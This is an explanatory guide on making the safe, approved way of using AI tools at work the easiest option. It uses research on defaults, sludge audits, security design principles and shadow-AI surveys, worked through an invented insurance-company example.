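# Making the safe option the easiest one when deploying AI tools

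## What it means for the safe option to be the easiest

A default is the option that applies if a person changes nothing, such as a box that is already ticked or the program that opens when someone clicks a file. People tend to keep defaults and avoid options that take time and effort. Designers of pension schemes, organ-donor registers and computer systems have worked with both tendencies for decades. Both also affect how people use AI tools, whatever the written rules are. An organisation that wants people to use AI safely can arrange its settings and procedures so that the safe way of working is also the easiest.

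An employee of an insurance company might have to summarise a customer's forty-page complaint by this afternoon. The company pays for an AI tool under a contract that forbids the vendor from keeping the text. To get access, the employee must fill in a request form, state a business purpose and wait two days for a manager to sign. A free chatbot is one click away. Company policy forbids pasting customer data into it, but nothing else prevents the employee from doing so.

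### The terms, applied to the case

The approved tool is the *safe option*, the way of using a tool that keeps its protections in place and follows the applicable rules. "Compliant option" means the same. The insurer is the *deployer*, the organisation that puts an AI tool into use, as distinct from the vendor that makes it. The default in this company is having no approved tool, because that is what an employee gets by doing nothing, though probably nobody there chose it as the default.

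*Friction* is the time, steps, attention or knowledge that an option requires. The form, the two-day wait and working out which tool the policy allows are all friction. In *Rethinking Nudge*, Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2020) separate the "mechanical" effort of selecting something other than the default from the effort of learning enough to know whether to do so. A deployer can reduce the mechanical effort to a single click, but people who cannot tell what the click does may still not choose that option.

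Some friction is useful, such as a form that makes a manager think about who needs access. *Sludge* is friction that makes it harder for people to choose an option that would be good for them or others, without a purpose that justifies it. The form is sludge if managers sign every request without reading it. The economist Richard Thaler defined sludge more narrowly to Quartz, as "friction and bad intentions." The wider definition suits a deployer better, because the employee loses the same two days whether or not the form was written with bad intentions.

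The approved tool is now *opt-in*, meaning it applies only to people who choose it. If the insurer installed it on every laptop and let people remove it, the tool would be *opt-out* and would apply to everyone who didn't refuse it. A default that most people keep is *sticky*, and one that most people leave is *slippery*. Deployers can make a default stickier by making it harder to leave, but past some point people no longer have a free choice. Lemken (2021), in *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges*, classes an opt-out as costly if it takes more than a minute or the equivalent of one euro, or if some people cannot do it at all. Lemken argues that such designs can come close to a ban.

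A *required choice* has no default, so people must choose for themselves. The insurer could show each new employee a screen offering the approved tool or no AI tool, with neither selected, and require an answer before they continue. An *interlock* makes the unsafe action impossible until a condition is met, so employees can't opt out of it as they can with a default. For instance, the insurer's file system might release a complaint to an AI tool only after software has removed the customer's name.

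### Why people keep defaults

*Partitioning default effects* (Dinner et al., 2011) lists three explanations for default effects: effort, implied endorsement and reference dependence. Later writers call them ease, endorsement and endowment.

The most obvious reason people keep a default is that keeping it takes no effort and changing it takes some. If the approved assistant opens in a side panel whenever an employee opens a document, using another one means finding a website, making an account and copying the text across. Many people will also never compare the two, because they only check whether the assistant in front of them is good enough.

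Endorsement means that people read the default as advice. An employee who finds that the approved tool deletes conversations after thirty days will probably assume that someone competent chose that period for a reason. This effect depends on trust. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which defaults worked less well on people who distrusted whoever had set them. Staff who suspect that their employer picked the tool to read their prompts will take the same default as a warning.

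Because of the endowment effect, people see the default as something they already have, and giving it up feels like a loss. Suppose a team's AI agent (a system that takes actions such as running commands or sending messages) has had access to the whole shared drive for a year. If its access is then limited to one folder, the team will feel that something has been taken away. If the agent had started with one folder, the team would have thought of that as normal and asked for more when a task needed it. The effect favours whichever setting came first, which is a reason to choose the safe one before launch.

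How much each mechanism contributes is less certain. Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 datasets that compared opt-out with opt-in, and had two trained coders rate how strongly each study's design triggered each mechanism. Defaults had larger effects in studies the coders rated higher for endorsement or endowment. Ease made no detectable difference, which weakens the case for making the safe option easy. But the ratings were rough, the endowment result weakened in a re-analysis, and few of the studies had varied the difficulty of opting out. Governments do vary it. Chile, for example, once replaced a tick-box for refusing organ donation with a notarised statement. Ease did matter in the one laboratory comparison in Lemken's review, where 59% of people gave the full preselected donation when they had to solve small puzzles to opt out, against 34% when they could opt out without solving any.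 Ease probably matters a good deal when the differences in effort are large, as they are between a two-day wait and one click.

*Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, the same research team's article for general readers in Behavioral Scientist, advises designers to ask which of the three effects a planned default will trigger. For the insurer, all three currently favour the chatbot, because it is quicker, colleagues use it openly, and the employee already has an account at home.

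### A simple model of choice and harm

A person takes the safe option when its benefit minus its friction is greater than the alternative's. In an invented example, the approved tool would save the employee 60 minutes on the complaint, and the chatbot would save 50. The approved tool requires a form that takes 20 minutes and a wait that the employee counts as another 30, while the chatbot has 1 minute of friction. The net saving is then 10 minutes with the approved tool and 49 with the chatbot. If the approved tool were already open on the laptop, with 1 minute of friction, it would save 59 minutes, more than the chatbot. Doing the work by hand saves nothing, but some people will choose it if both tools are troublesome enough.

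The customer whose complaint might leak appears nowhere in this sum, unless the employee happens to think of them. For the deployer the leak is the main thing, so the deployer needs a second sum:

*Expected harm = number of uses × the sum, over all options, of (share of uses that take the option × harm rate of the option)*

Suppose the insurer is comparing two designs, again with invented numbers. In the first, the approved tool has strict controls, and staff must fill in the form to use it. In the second, the company drops the form, puts the tool on every laptop and loosens some controls. The tool then leaks customer data twice as often as in the first design. Staff use AI 10,000 times a month in both cases, and the free chatbot leaks customer data in 20 of every 1,000 uses.

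| Design | Share using approved tool | Leaks per 1,000 uses of approved tool | Share using free chatbot | Expected leaks per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, behind a form | 60% | 1 | 40% | 86 |
| Looser, on every laptop | 95% | 2 | 5% | 29 |

The first figure, 86 leaks, comes from 10,000 × (0.60 × 0.001 + 0.40 × 0.020). Of those, 80 happen in the chatbot, where the strict controls have no effect. The less protective tool cuts expected harm by two thirds because nearly everyone uses it.

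Different numbers can reverse the result. The strict design does better if more than 90% of uses stay with it, or if the chatbot is nearly as safe as the approved tool. At 3 leaks per 1,000 in the chatbot, for example, the strict design produces 18 leaks and the looser one 20.5. People may also use an easy tool more, and if use roughly tripled, the looser design would lose its advantage. The model treats all uses as alike, but the people who bypass the form may have the most urgent and sensitive files. A deployer has to find out the harm rates and the share of uses that go to each tool, and a written policy leaves out the shares.

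### Where the idea came from

Computer security had worked out most of this by 1975, when *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder) gave eight design principles for protecting stored information. Universities still teach them, and Levchenko's 2017 lecture slides, *Principles*, reproduce the original page. One principle, *fail-safe defaults*, is that a system should refuse access unless someone has granted it. When such a system goes wrong, it tends to refuse someone who should have access, and that person soon complains, whereas a system that admits everyone except those on a list tends to let in someone it shouldn't, and nobody may notice.

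Another of the eight is *psychological acceptability*, which means the interface should be easy enough to use "that users routinely and automatically apply the protection mechanisms correctly," as quoted in *24 Deadly Sins of Software Security*, a guide for programmers.

The insurer's form follows the first principle and breaks the second. Saltzer and Schroeder call such a form a "prescript", a rule to follow before getting access, meant to let someone judge whether the access is needed. But refusing access only protects data if every route to the data passes through the check, which Saltzer and Schroeder list as a separate principle, *complete mediation*. The free chatbot is a route that the insurer does not check. Refusal can be the wrong default for other reasons too. Massacci argues in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security* that the old principles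 may no longer be enough for connected devices, cars and planes.

*Users Are Not the Enemy* (Adams and Sasse, 1999) provides evidence from real workplaces. Adams and Sasse collected 139 questionnaires on passwords, about half from one technology company, and then interviewed 30 people there and at a construction firm. Half of the respondents wrote their passwords down in some form, and the other half left the question blank. Several said they chose easy passwords or wrote them down because they had to change them every month. Keeping one word and adding a number was also common. Adams and Sasse describe a circle in which the security department sees careless users and tightens the rules, which then take more effort to follow, so users care less and evade them more.

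The study relies on people's own accounts, and Adams and Sasse did not count break-ins, so it shows that strict rules led people to evade them but only suggests that the rules caused harm. It also shows that people don't always take the easiest path. At the construction firm, where threats were plain to see, staff were exemplary with their own passwords. Knowing why a protection exists seems to make employees see more benefit in it, which can work as well as reducing the effort it takes.

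The terms "nudge" and "sludge" come from behavioural economics. Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein published *Nudge* in 2008. UChicago News' *How much can you 'nudge' for good?* describes nudges as small manipulations of everyday choices, such as boxes ticked by default or snacks by the checkout. In a 2018 editorial, *Nudge, not sludge*, Thaler restated the aim as helping people choose better "as judged by themselves", without removing any options, and used "sludge" for designs that make wise decisions harder.

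### Does steering by default bypass people's judgment?

The main ethical objection to defaults is that they work because people fail to notice them, so whoever sets a default influences people without giving them anything to think about. Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, reports that critics call this manipulation and a threat to autonomy. Organ donation is the standard example, because under an opt-out law some citizens become donors without ever consciously agreeing. Lemken also objects on welfare grounds, because one default for everybody will suit some people badly, and those least sure of themselves may be the least likely to change it.

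The objection is especially strong at work. Thaler's test is whether people are better off in their own judgment, but the insurer's default mostly protects customers and the company, and may leave the employee slightly worse off. It has to be defended instead on the grounds that the employee has duties to the customer, and the insurer can only make that argument honestly if it tells staff what the default is for.

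One reply is that some default is usually unavoidable. The insurer already has one, and it sends people to the chatbot. *Choice without Awareness* (Smith, Goldstein and Johnson, 2013) grants that defaults can be "hidden persuaders" but still concludes that ignoring them is not a sound option. This justifies having a default, but not any particular one. A deployer can also sometimes avoid a default by requiring people to choose. Lemken favours requiring a choice where people know the subject, but warns that it can leave them worse off where the matter is technical or confusing, and many AI settings are both.

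Defaults work about as well when designers disclose them, so designers don't need to hide them. The philosopher Luc Bovens suggested in 2009 that nudges "work best in the dark". Experimenters have since tested this, usually by adding a message that points out the default and comparing the results. In Michaelsen's review of default experiments with real stakes, only one study found that disclosure weakened the effect. In that study, the share of participants who gave away part of a 50-cent bonus fell from 62% to 50%.

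Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, pooled 23 publications, most of them about defaults, with 15,855 participants in total. Disclosed nudges did slightly better than undisclosed ones, by 0.12 standard deviations, but that advantage is doubtful. Two corrections for publication bias brought it to around zero, while a third raised it to 0.40, and it disappeared when Bruns and colleagues looked only at studies that included a group with no nudge. Some of the disclosure messages also asked participants to help the researchers, which is itself a nudge. The pooled results show no clear loss from disclosure, but almost all of them come from online and laboratory choices with little at stake, and only two come from the field.

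Michaelsen raises a harder problem, which is that many participants did not understand the disclosures. In several studies, only about half, or fewer, could answer a simple multiple-choice question about the message. In another pair of experiments, about a third of people noticed an undisclosed preselection, and pointing it out raised that to just under 60%. Given how many people did not understand the message, it is unsurprising that their choices stayed the same. The experiments therefore support the practical claim that a deployer risks little by disclosing a default, but they give weaker support to the moral claim that people who fully understood the default would have kept it anyway.

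Michaelsen proposes that a disclosure meant to protect autonomy should tell people at least that something is trying to influence them, and towards what. The insurer could do that with two sentences beside the setting, one saying that the company made this tool the default to keep customer files under its contract, and the other explaining how to ask for a different tool.

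## How far a default moves people, and when it fails

To estimate the expected harm of a design, the insurer has to predict how many of its staff will keep the default. It can start with the average effect in past studies. Jachimowicz and colleagues calculated this average from their 58 datasets, which covered 73,675 people, more than half of them in a single German trial of green electricity tariffs. On average, preselecting an option raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations compared with making people opt in. In the 38 datasets with a yes-or-no choice, the difference was about 27 percentage points.

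### Reading the average

The 0.68 is a value of Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If the outcome is an amount, such as money donated, and the amounts follow a bell curve, then a *d* of 0.68 means that the average person with the default gives more than about three quarters of the people without it. For yes-or-no choices, Jachimowicz and colleagues used a conversion:

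*d = 2 × arcsin(√p₁) − 2 × arcsin(√p₀)*

Here p₀ is the share who choose the option when they have to opt in, and p₁ is the share who end up with it when it is the default. The same *d* is worth a different number of percentage points depending on where p₀ starts, as these conversions of 0.68 show:

| Share choosing the option when they must opt in | Share with the option when it is the default | Difference |
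|---|---|---|
| 5% | 29% | 24 points |
| 30% | 63% | 33 points |
| 50% | 81% | 31 points |
| 80% | 98% | 18 points |

The first row matters most for safety settings. If hardly anyone would choose a setting unprompted, making it the default increases its use almost sixfold when the default has average strength, but most people still opt out.

Few defaults have an average effect, though. Of the 58 results, 46 showed a clear increase, ten showed no clear effect and two showed a clear decrease. The 95% confidence interval, 0.53 to 0.83, shows how precisely researchers know the average, but it is a poor guide to the effect of the next default someone sets. A better guide is I², the proportion of the variation between results that sampling error does not explain, which was about 98%. Nearly two thirds of the variation was between studies in the same article, so even one research team working on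 one topic could get quite different results from one study to the next.

Jachimowicz and colleagues could explain little of the differences. Accounting for every study feature and mechanism they had coded lowered I² only to 92%. Defaults had larger effects on consumer purchases and probably smaller effects on environmental choices, perhaps because people hold environmental preferences more strongly, though the researchers call this speculation. They detected no difference between laboratory and field studies, or between choices that mainly benefit the chooser and choices that mainly benefit others. The last result is mildly encouraging for the insurer, whose default mainly protects its customers.

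### The dispute over nudges in general

The claim that "nudging doesn't work", which some readers will have heard, is probably based on a different and much larger pool of studies. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) combined 447 effects from 212 publications, covering nudges such as reminders, simpler labels, comparisons with the neighbours and defaults. The average effect was *d* = 0.43, corrected from the 0.45 first published. Defaults had a larger average effect, 0.62 in the first version.

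Small studies in this pool tended to report larger effects, as would happen if researchers and journals had left failed small studies unpublished. Two teams reanalysed the data with methods meant to correct for this. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, got a corrected average effect of 0.04. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three corrections and got −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08.

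Neither team showed that defaults fail. Maier and colleagues separately analysed nudges that change how options are arranged, a group that includes defaults. The corrected average effect was 0.12, and the evidence was about evenly balanced between some effect and none. When they kept only the most precise estimate from each study, the average rose to 0.23, and the data favoured an effect by about three to one. Szaszi and colleagues exempt defaults from their scepticism, citing the 0.68 from Jachimowicz and colleagues.

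It is harder to say how much the same bias affects the 0.68 figure. Jachimowicz and colleagues ran a test that estimates which results are missing from a literature. It suggested that eight studies with *larger* effects were missing, and adding them raised the average to 0.80. They warn that such tests are unreliable when results vary this much. But Joe, Leif and Uri (2022) offer a plausible reason for the odd result in *Meaningless Means #1*, a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada. They suggest that many researchers no longer test defaults because they think they know the answer.

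The three bloggers mainly object to averaging such different things at all. The largest food effect in the pool, a *d* of 3.08, came from a study in which a cafeteria served bigger portions of pasta on some days and customers ate more. Barbara Rolls, who co-wrote the study, told them that it involved no nudging. They write that a sensible person asked to forecast a nudge's effect would reply by asking exactly what was planned.

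Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?*, a reply from September 2026, criticises the two reanalyses for assuming that the true effects of nudges form a symmetrical bell curve. In the data, 91% of the estimates are positive, and many are small. If the curve is centred near zero, a great many negative results must exist that were never published. That may be so, but the data would look much the same if most nudges did very little, a few did a lot, and hardly any backfired. In the reanalyses' own models, the positive true effects average 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the model.

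Those last two figures are less reassuring than they seem. The positive half of any wide bell curve has a positive average, which is 0.40 for a curve centred on exactly zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. So the reply does establish that some nudges work, which the critics had also allowed, but a designer does not know in advance which half a new nudge will fall into. Bakdash and Marusich (2022), in *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means*, found that about 63% of the effects in the pool are smaller than its average, because a few very large ones pull it up.

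Effects also vary too widely for forecasting. In the first version of their paper, Mertens and colleagues expected 95% of nudges to have an effect between −0.48 and 1.39, and about 15% to backfire. If 30% of people would choose an option unprompted, effects in that range would move that share to anywhere from 11% to 91%, using the conversion above.

In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) obtained the records of every trial by two American "nudge units", teams that apply behavioural science to public services. Nudges raised the share of people who did the desired thing by an average of 1.4 percentage points in 126 government trials, with more than 23 million people, compared with 8.7 points in 26 academic papers. The typical nudged group had about 10,000 people in the government trials and 484 in the academic papers, and DellaVigna and Linos conclude that small samples combined with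 selective publication could account for the whole gap. When they asked people to predict the government result, the median guess was 4 points, while people who ran nudges for a living guessed just under 2.

DellaVigna and Linos excluded defaults from both samples in this comparison because the nudge units could rarely change them. This removed one government trial and two academic ones. They add that defaults tend to have larger effects. A deployer who emails staff a reminder about the approved AI tool may therefore see an effect as small as 1.4 points, but that figure can't be used to predict the effect of preinstalling the tool.

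### A national default that most people left

A better test of defaults at scale comes from Germany. *Opt-in or Opt-out?* (Bucher-Koenen, Wallossek and Winter, 2026) studied people whose main work was a "mini-job", paying at most €400 a month, or €450 from 2013. Until the end of 2012, these workers paid into the public pension only if they opted in. From January 2013, the government enrolled everyone who started a new mini-job unless they opted out on a one-page form. The costs and benefits of enrolling did not change on that date, so a sudden jump in enrolment would show the default's effect.

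The default raised enrolment in the first month of a job from 6% to 29%, an estimated effect of 23 percentage points. This is about 0.64 on Cohen's scale, close to the average effect in Jachimowicz and colleagues' pool of studies. About 70% of workers opted out at once, so the default was slippery in the terms used here. American workplace pensions with automatic enrolment commonly reach participation of around 90%, partly because many more employees were already joining before enrolment became automatic.

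The researchers also followed 10,376 people who had started jobs under both systems. Of these, 63% never enrolled, 2% always enrolled, and only 17% followed the default each time. The rest were inconsistent.

Most workers had little reason to stay in. Someone earning €450 a month paid about €17.50 in contributions, and a year of these payments added 93 cents to their monthly pension. They would need to draw the pension for roughly 19 years to get the money back. The default's effect varied with the financial stakes. It was 14 points smaller for workers who earned so little that they had to top up a minimum contribution, and 9 points larger for workers within a year of qualifying for some type of pension, for whom enrolling could be worth a lot.

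In a linked survey of 821 people, about a quarter were wrong at least once about whether they were enrolled. The default moved them by about 41 points, compared with 21 for people who always knew. Many of these jobs had started years before the survey, so the link may partly run the other way, since people who ignore their pension paperwork will both stay enrolled and be unaware of it. Either way, the default had its largest effect on people who weren't paying attention. It also didn't select for the people it suited. About half of the workers were short of ready cash, and they were no more likely than the others to opt out of a scheme that locked their money away.

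Bucher-Koenen and colleagues conclude that defaults are weaker where incentives are low, the options are simple and opting out is easy. Their data directly support the first condition. The form was equally simple throughout, so the evidence for the other two comes mainly from comparison with pensions elsewhere. The three conditions still describe many AI settings fairly well. A menu switch is simple and takes a second to turn off, and the person who turns it off would seldom gain anything personally by leaving it on.

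The effect was smaller among people still in the job a year later, at 16 points. Few workers opted out late, and the researchers attributed most of the drop to differences between people who stay in such jobs and people who leave. A deployer shouldn't count on late opt-outs being as rare with an AI setting. A monthly pension deduction is easy to overlook, but a setting that slows someone down gives them a new reason to turn it off every day.

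### When someone wants people to leave

Employers in Germany paid the same pension contribution whether or not a worker enrolled, and nobody was trying to talk workers out of the pension. Lauren Willis, an American law professor, studied what happens when a business loses money every time a customer keeps the default.

Her case is a US rule on bank overdrafts that took effect in 2010. When customers spent more than they had, banks often let the payment through and charged a fee averaging $27. Under the new rule, a bank could charge for overdrafts at cash machines and on one-off card purchases only if the customer had agreed to it. If customers did nothing, the bank would refuse the payment. The Federal Reserve, which wrote the rule, cited the success of automatic enrolment in pensions and expected this default to hold too. To protect the default, it required customers to take an active step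 to leave it, and required banks to give everyone the same account terms and explain the fees in a separate notice.

Willis (2013) reports in *When Nudges Fail* that many customers left the default anyway, especially those the rule was meant to help. At one large bank, 53% of customers who had overdrawn ten or more times a year agreed to the fees within months, compared with 21% of those who had overdrawn fewer than four times. A government study of several large banks found that only 15% of all accounts had left the default by the end of 2010, but 45% of the heaviest users had. By 2012, some of these banks were signing up more than half of their new customers.

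So most accounts at the large banks kept the default. But before the rule, frequent overdrafters had paid more than 90% of all overdraft fees, so the default was failing for the customers who bore most of the harm. Banks' total overdraft income fell by less than 15%, by one estimate. That figure is only a rough measure of the default's effect, because it includes fees on cheques and regular payments, which the rule did not cover, and because the average fee had meanwhile gone up.

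It is unlikely that the customers simply wanted the service. In a 2012 survey, more than three quarters of people who had recently overdrawn said they would rather have a card payment refused than pay a $35 fee. Willis attributes the result to four conditions: the banks had a strong motive to oppose the default, they had constant access to the customer, the choice was confusing, and customers were unsure what they wanted.

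The banks used their access to customers to promote the overdraft service. They mailed stamped reply cards that needed only a tick, added a button to cash machine screens, and stationed employees beside the machines to recommend the service. They also telephoned people who often overdrew. On the forms for new accounts, customers had to tick one box to accept the fees or another to refuse them, so keeping the default took as much effort as leaving it. This practice, which the Federal Reserve permitted, turned the default into a required choice on a page the bank had written. Some banks blocked online banking until the customer clicked one button or the other.

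Customers' confusion and uncertainty helped the banks. Many banks offered at least four ways of handling an overdraft, under names like "Courtesy Pay" and "Bounce Protection". Most customers did not expect to overdraw, so the decision seemed unimportant. Of those who had paid an overdraft fee in the past year, 90% said they had overdrawn by mistake.

Willis's last two conditions are consistent with the tendency of confused or unsure people to keep a default, which Willis notes and the German survey suggests, because the outcome depends on whether someone is pushing them to change it. A confused person left alone does nothing, but a bank employee standing at the machine with a friendly explanation can easily change that person's mind. A deployer therefore has little assurance that staff will keep a setting just because they don't understand it. They may keep it only until someone tells them,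 rightly or wrongly, that they'd be better off without it.

### Leaving a default without knowing what it does

People can also opt out of a default they don't understand, even when no one pushes them to. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar call this *uninformed opt-out*. It happens because learning about a default takes effort, and they show that people can become more likely to opt out when it takes more effort.

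Suppose the insurer's approved tool replaces customers' names with codes before it sends any text to the AI model. This masking is on by default, and an employee can turn it off with one click. The employee guesses that there is a 60% chance that turning it off will save them ten minutes a week, and a 40% chance that it will add ten minutes of work, because they will have to take the names out by hand. Turning it off without finding out which is true would save them 2 minutes a week on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10). If they found out first, they would turn it off only if that saved time, and would save 6 minutes a week on average (0.6 × 10). Finding out is therefore worth 4 minutes a week to them.

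If the explanation takes three minutes to read, employees like this one will read it, and if their guesses are right on average, 40% of them will keep the masking. If it takes eight minutes, none will read it and all will turn the masking off. If they instead thought the masking was more likely than not to be worth keeping, with the odds reversed, the same eight-minute explanation would lead all of them to keep it. So when a setting is hard to understand, people act on their first guess about it. Staff who have used clumsy security software before will probably guess that a new protection is in their way. A one-line description beside the switch, saying what the masking does and when it slows people down, would take little effort to add and could prevent that mistake.

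### Forecasting whether people will keep a default

The studies do not supply a number that a deployer can borrow, but they do suggest what to ask before relying on a default:

1. What exactly happens if the person does nothing, and what must they do to leave? DellaVigna and Linos did not count a pre-booked vaccination appointment as a default, because someone who did nothing would still go unvaccinated. An approved AI tool that staff have to remember to open has the same weakness.
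2. How many people would choose the option without the default? The deployer can leave the setting off for a small pilot group and count how many turn it on. Jachimowicz and colleagues also recommend a group that has to choose, which shows what people want when they can't ignore the question.
3. Who loses time or money by keeping it, and how often do they notice? These people need a forecast of their own.
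4. Who gains if people leave, and can they reach them? It may be a vendor with a pop-up message, or a team leader with a target to meet.
5. What do people think the setting does? Asking five or six of them will usually reveal whether their first guess favours keeping it.

The answers can go into a rough formula:

*Share who keep the default = share who would have opted in + (share who would not have × the fraction of those who stay anyway)*

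Past cases give some idea of that last fraction. In Germany, 6% would have opted in and 29% stayed, so about a quarter of the other 94% stayed. In an American pension study that Willis cites, automatic enrolment nearly doubled participation, to over 85%, so roughly three quarters of those who would not have joined by themselves stayed in. Two cases can't set firm limits, and the fraction could well be lower if someone works against the default, as the banks did. They are still a better starting point than the average effect, because the deployer can compare their circumstances with its own.

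In an example with invented numbers, the insurer estimates how many employees would keep masking on if it were the default. It has 300 employees who occasionally summarise complaints and rarely need a customer's name. Another 100 write letters to customers all day and have to put each name back by hand, while their team leader counts the letters they finish. In a pilot with masking off by default, 10% of the summarisers and 5% of the letter-writers turned it on. The insurer assumes that three quarters of the remaining summarisers would leave masking on, as in the American pensions, because they have little reason to turn it off. For the remaining letter-writers, it assumes a quarter, as in Germany, and suspects that this is too high.

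| Group | Would have turned it on | Fraction of the rest who stay | Forecast share keeping it | AI uses per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 summarisers | 10% | 75% | 78% | 3,000 |
| 100 letter-writers | 5% | 25% | 29% | 7,000 |

About 65% of the staff would keep the masking, so the default is sticky. But as with overdrafts, the protection is missing where the exposure is greatest. The letter-writers account for most of the use, and if people within each group use the tool equally often, only about 43% of uses would have the names masked.

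The insurer would do better to have the tool automatically put the real names back into the finished letter, inside the company's own system, than to make the switch harder to find. Hiding the switch would annoy the letter-writers without removing their reason for using it. If the names were restored automatically, keeping the masking on would add almost no work for the letter-writers, and the team leader would have no reason to object to it. Before putting the setting on every laptop, the insurer can write down a new forecast for each group, run the revised version with a few dozen people from both, and compare the results with the forecasts.

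## Finding out which option is easiest now

Forecasting what staff will do requires knowing how much effort their present options take. A deployer can measure that with a *sludge audit*, in which someone goes through a process as a user would and records the time, cost and difficulty of each step. Cass Sunstein's *Sludge Audits* proposed the idea for both firms and governments. The government of New South Wales, Australia, turned it into a standard method and has helped to run more than 110 audits.

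### What published audits measure and save

The NSW Behavioural Insights Unit's *Making government easier by eliminating 'sludge'* (2021) divides an audit into two parts. Auditors work out how long a process takes and what that time costs the customer and the government. They also use a set of scales to rate how hard each step is on the customer.

Timing each option captures only part of how hard it is to use. The OECD's *Fixing frictions* (2024), which draws on audits by 16 governments, lists four psychological costs: search costs (looking for information), decision costs (comparing options whose differences are unclear), cognitive costs (working out what a requirement means), and emotional costs (such as stress, stigma and a sense of lost control). An employee who has to explain to a manager why they need an AI tool may face all four.

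Some of the reported savings are large. A licensing agency rewrote its guidance for builders after an audit and received 32% fewer follow-up enquiries. A free-tree programme cut the time its customers spent by 73%, a saving the Behavioural Insights Unit valued at $213 per order. Heritage NSW, which protects historic sites, cut 41 hours from its handling of planning referrals by automating a manual step, according to *System wide regulatory and customer transformation*, a talk published by Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The agencies chose to publicise these successes, so the average audit probably saves less.

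The audits also found problems that the written procedure would not have revealed. The OECD's *Reducing frictions in public services* reports that people in Brazil gave up on a service because it told them to wait 48 hours, when the real wait was under 30 minutes. The NSW Behavioural Insights Unit's *The world's first sludge-a-thon to eliminate sludge and improve customer experience* describes another audit, which found that customers used the default login method even though it was slower in the long run.

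Adding a step can make a process easier. The NSW teaching authority added a question to its accreditation form, which helped applicants avoid a common mistake and saved them more than a day, according to the NSW Behavioural Insights Unit's *Sludge Academy paves the way to better government services*. But Alex Galassi of the same unit said in the talk that agencies sometimes make a form difficult on purpose to keep out ineligible people. In Galassi's experience, this makes the process harder for everyone and doesn't necessarily reduce the risk.

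### Auditing an AI tool

The same method works for an AI deployment, but the auditor also has to go through the unsafe routes, because the safe route only needs to be easier than the unsafe ones.

1. Ask about ten people from different teams what they used AI for last week, and what they wanted to use it for but didn't. Starting from a list of approved tools would leave out the tasks that no approved tool can do.
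2. For each task, write down every realistic way of doing it. These usually include the approved tool, a free chatbot, a personal account, an AI feature inside some other program, and doing the work by hand.
3. Have someone who doesn't run the process try each route from the beginning, with an ordinary account and an invented customer file, so that the test itself leaks nothing. At Heritage NSW, an employee from another team tried to nominate an item for the state heritage register and found it nearly impossible.
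4. Record the number of steps, the minutes of effort, the waiting time and what the person had to know. Keep effort and waiting separate, because a shorter form won't help if the delay is in someone's inbox.
5. For each step on the safe route, ask who uses the result and when it last changed a decision.
6. Remove the steps that protect nothing, shorten those that ask for too much, and automate those that apply a fixed rule. Then try all the routes again.

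For the insurer, part of the result might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Task and route | Steps | Effort | Waiting | What the employee must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a complaint, approved tool (first use) | 7 | 20 min | 2 days | Which tool is allowed, where the form is |
| Summarise a complaint, free chatbot | 2 | 1 min | None | Nothing new |
| Transcribe a customer's call, approved route | 9 | 15 min | 1 day | That the approved tool takes no audio, and which team makes transcripts |
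| Transcribe a customer's call, free phone app | 3 | 2 min | None | Nothing new |

Installing the approved tool on every laptop would fix the complaints, but staff would keep using the phone app for calls until the insurer bought a tool that accepts audio.

The knowledge column deserves as much attention as the minutes, because people who don't know what the policy says can't choose the compliant option on purpose, however few clicks it takes. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026) reports that in one software organisation, 41 of 65 staff were not aware of any AI policy and another 18 knew of one but were unclear on the details. Staff there also asked for tools suited to sensitive information.

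### The compliance budget

An audit of one tool can still underestimate the problem, because the AI form is only one of many security tasks an employee has to do. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The main factors were the drawbacks and benefits of compliance for the employee, and what the employee thought these were for the company. The researchers proposed that each person has a limited budget of effort for security, and starts to work around the rules after reaching a threshold.

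If that is right, a password change in the morning can make an employee less willing to fill in an AI form in the afternoon. A deployer can make room for a new AI check by dropping an unrelated chore, and should reserve the most demanding steps for where compliance matters most.

In a larger study, *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014) analysed 118 interviews at a multinational company and found that employees worked around security processes that were too burdensome. All the interviewees understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took active measures to protect it. Yet 38 had sometimes devised their own solutions because IT support was slow or access took too long to set up, and 13 described colleagues sharing logins for the same reason. One new team member used other people's accounts for about four months before getting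 access to the systems, then left shortly afterwards.

The researchers call these homemade arrangements *shadow security*, because staff meant them to be reasonably safe. One employee, for instance, copied files to an unencrypted memory stick but made sure to delete them afterwards. The interviewees volunteered through the company newsletter, so the counts may not represent the whole staff. Neither study measured anyone's budget, or showed that effort on one task leaves people less willing to make an effort on another. The studies are still good evidence that people weigh the effort of complying, and that many who evade a rule still care about what it protects.

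### What surveys of shadow AI can tell a deployer

*Shadow AI* means using AI tools at work that the employer has not approved. It is the most visible sign that the approved route is harder or does less. Surveys in 2026 gave very different estimates of how common it is.

The computer maker Lenovo surveyed 6,000 full-time employees of large organisations and found that between a fifth and a third of workers use AI outside the IT department's control, according to Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training*. *Shadow AI in government* (Butler, 2026) reports that Thomson Reuters, which sells information and software to professionals, found that 27% of government professionals used unsanctioned tools, compared with 34% across all industries. BlackFog's survey of 2,000 employees in Britain and America found that 49% used unsanctioned tools, according to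 IT Brief New Zealand's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026).

BlackFog sells security products that stop data from leaving a company, so it gains when managers worry about leaks. Butler and Lenovo also have something to sell. Butler's article ends by recommending "fiduciary-grade" tools, and Lenovo's report recommends standardising AI across a company's devices. Each sponsor also chose the questions, though none of this makes the numbers wrong.

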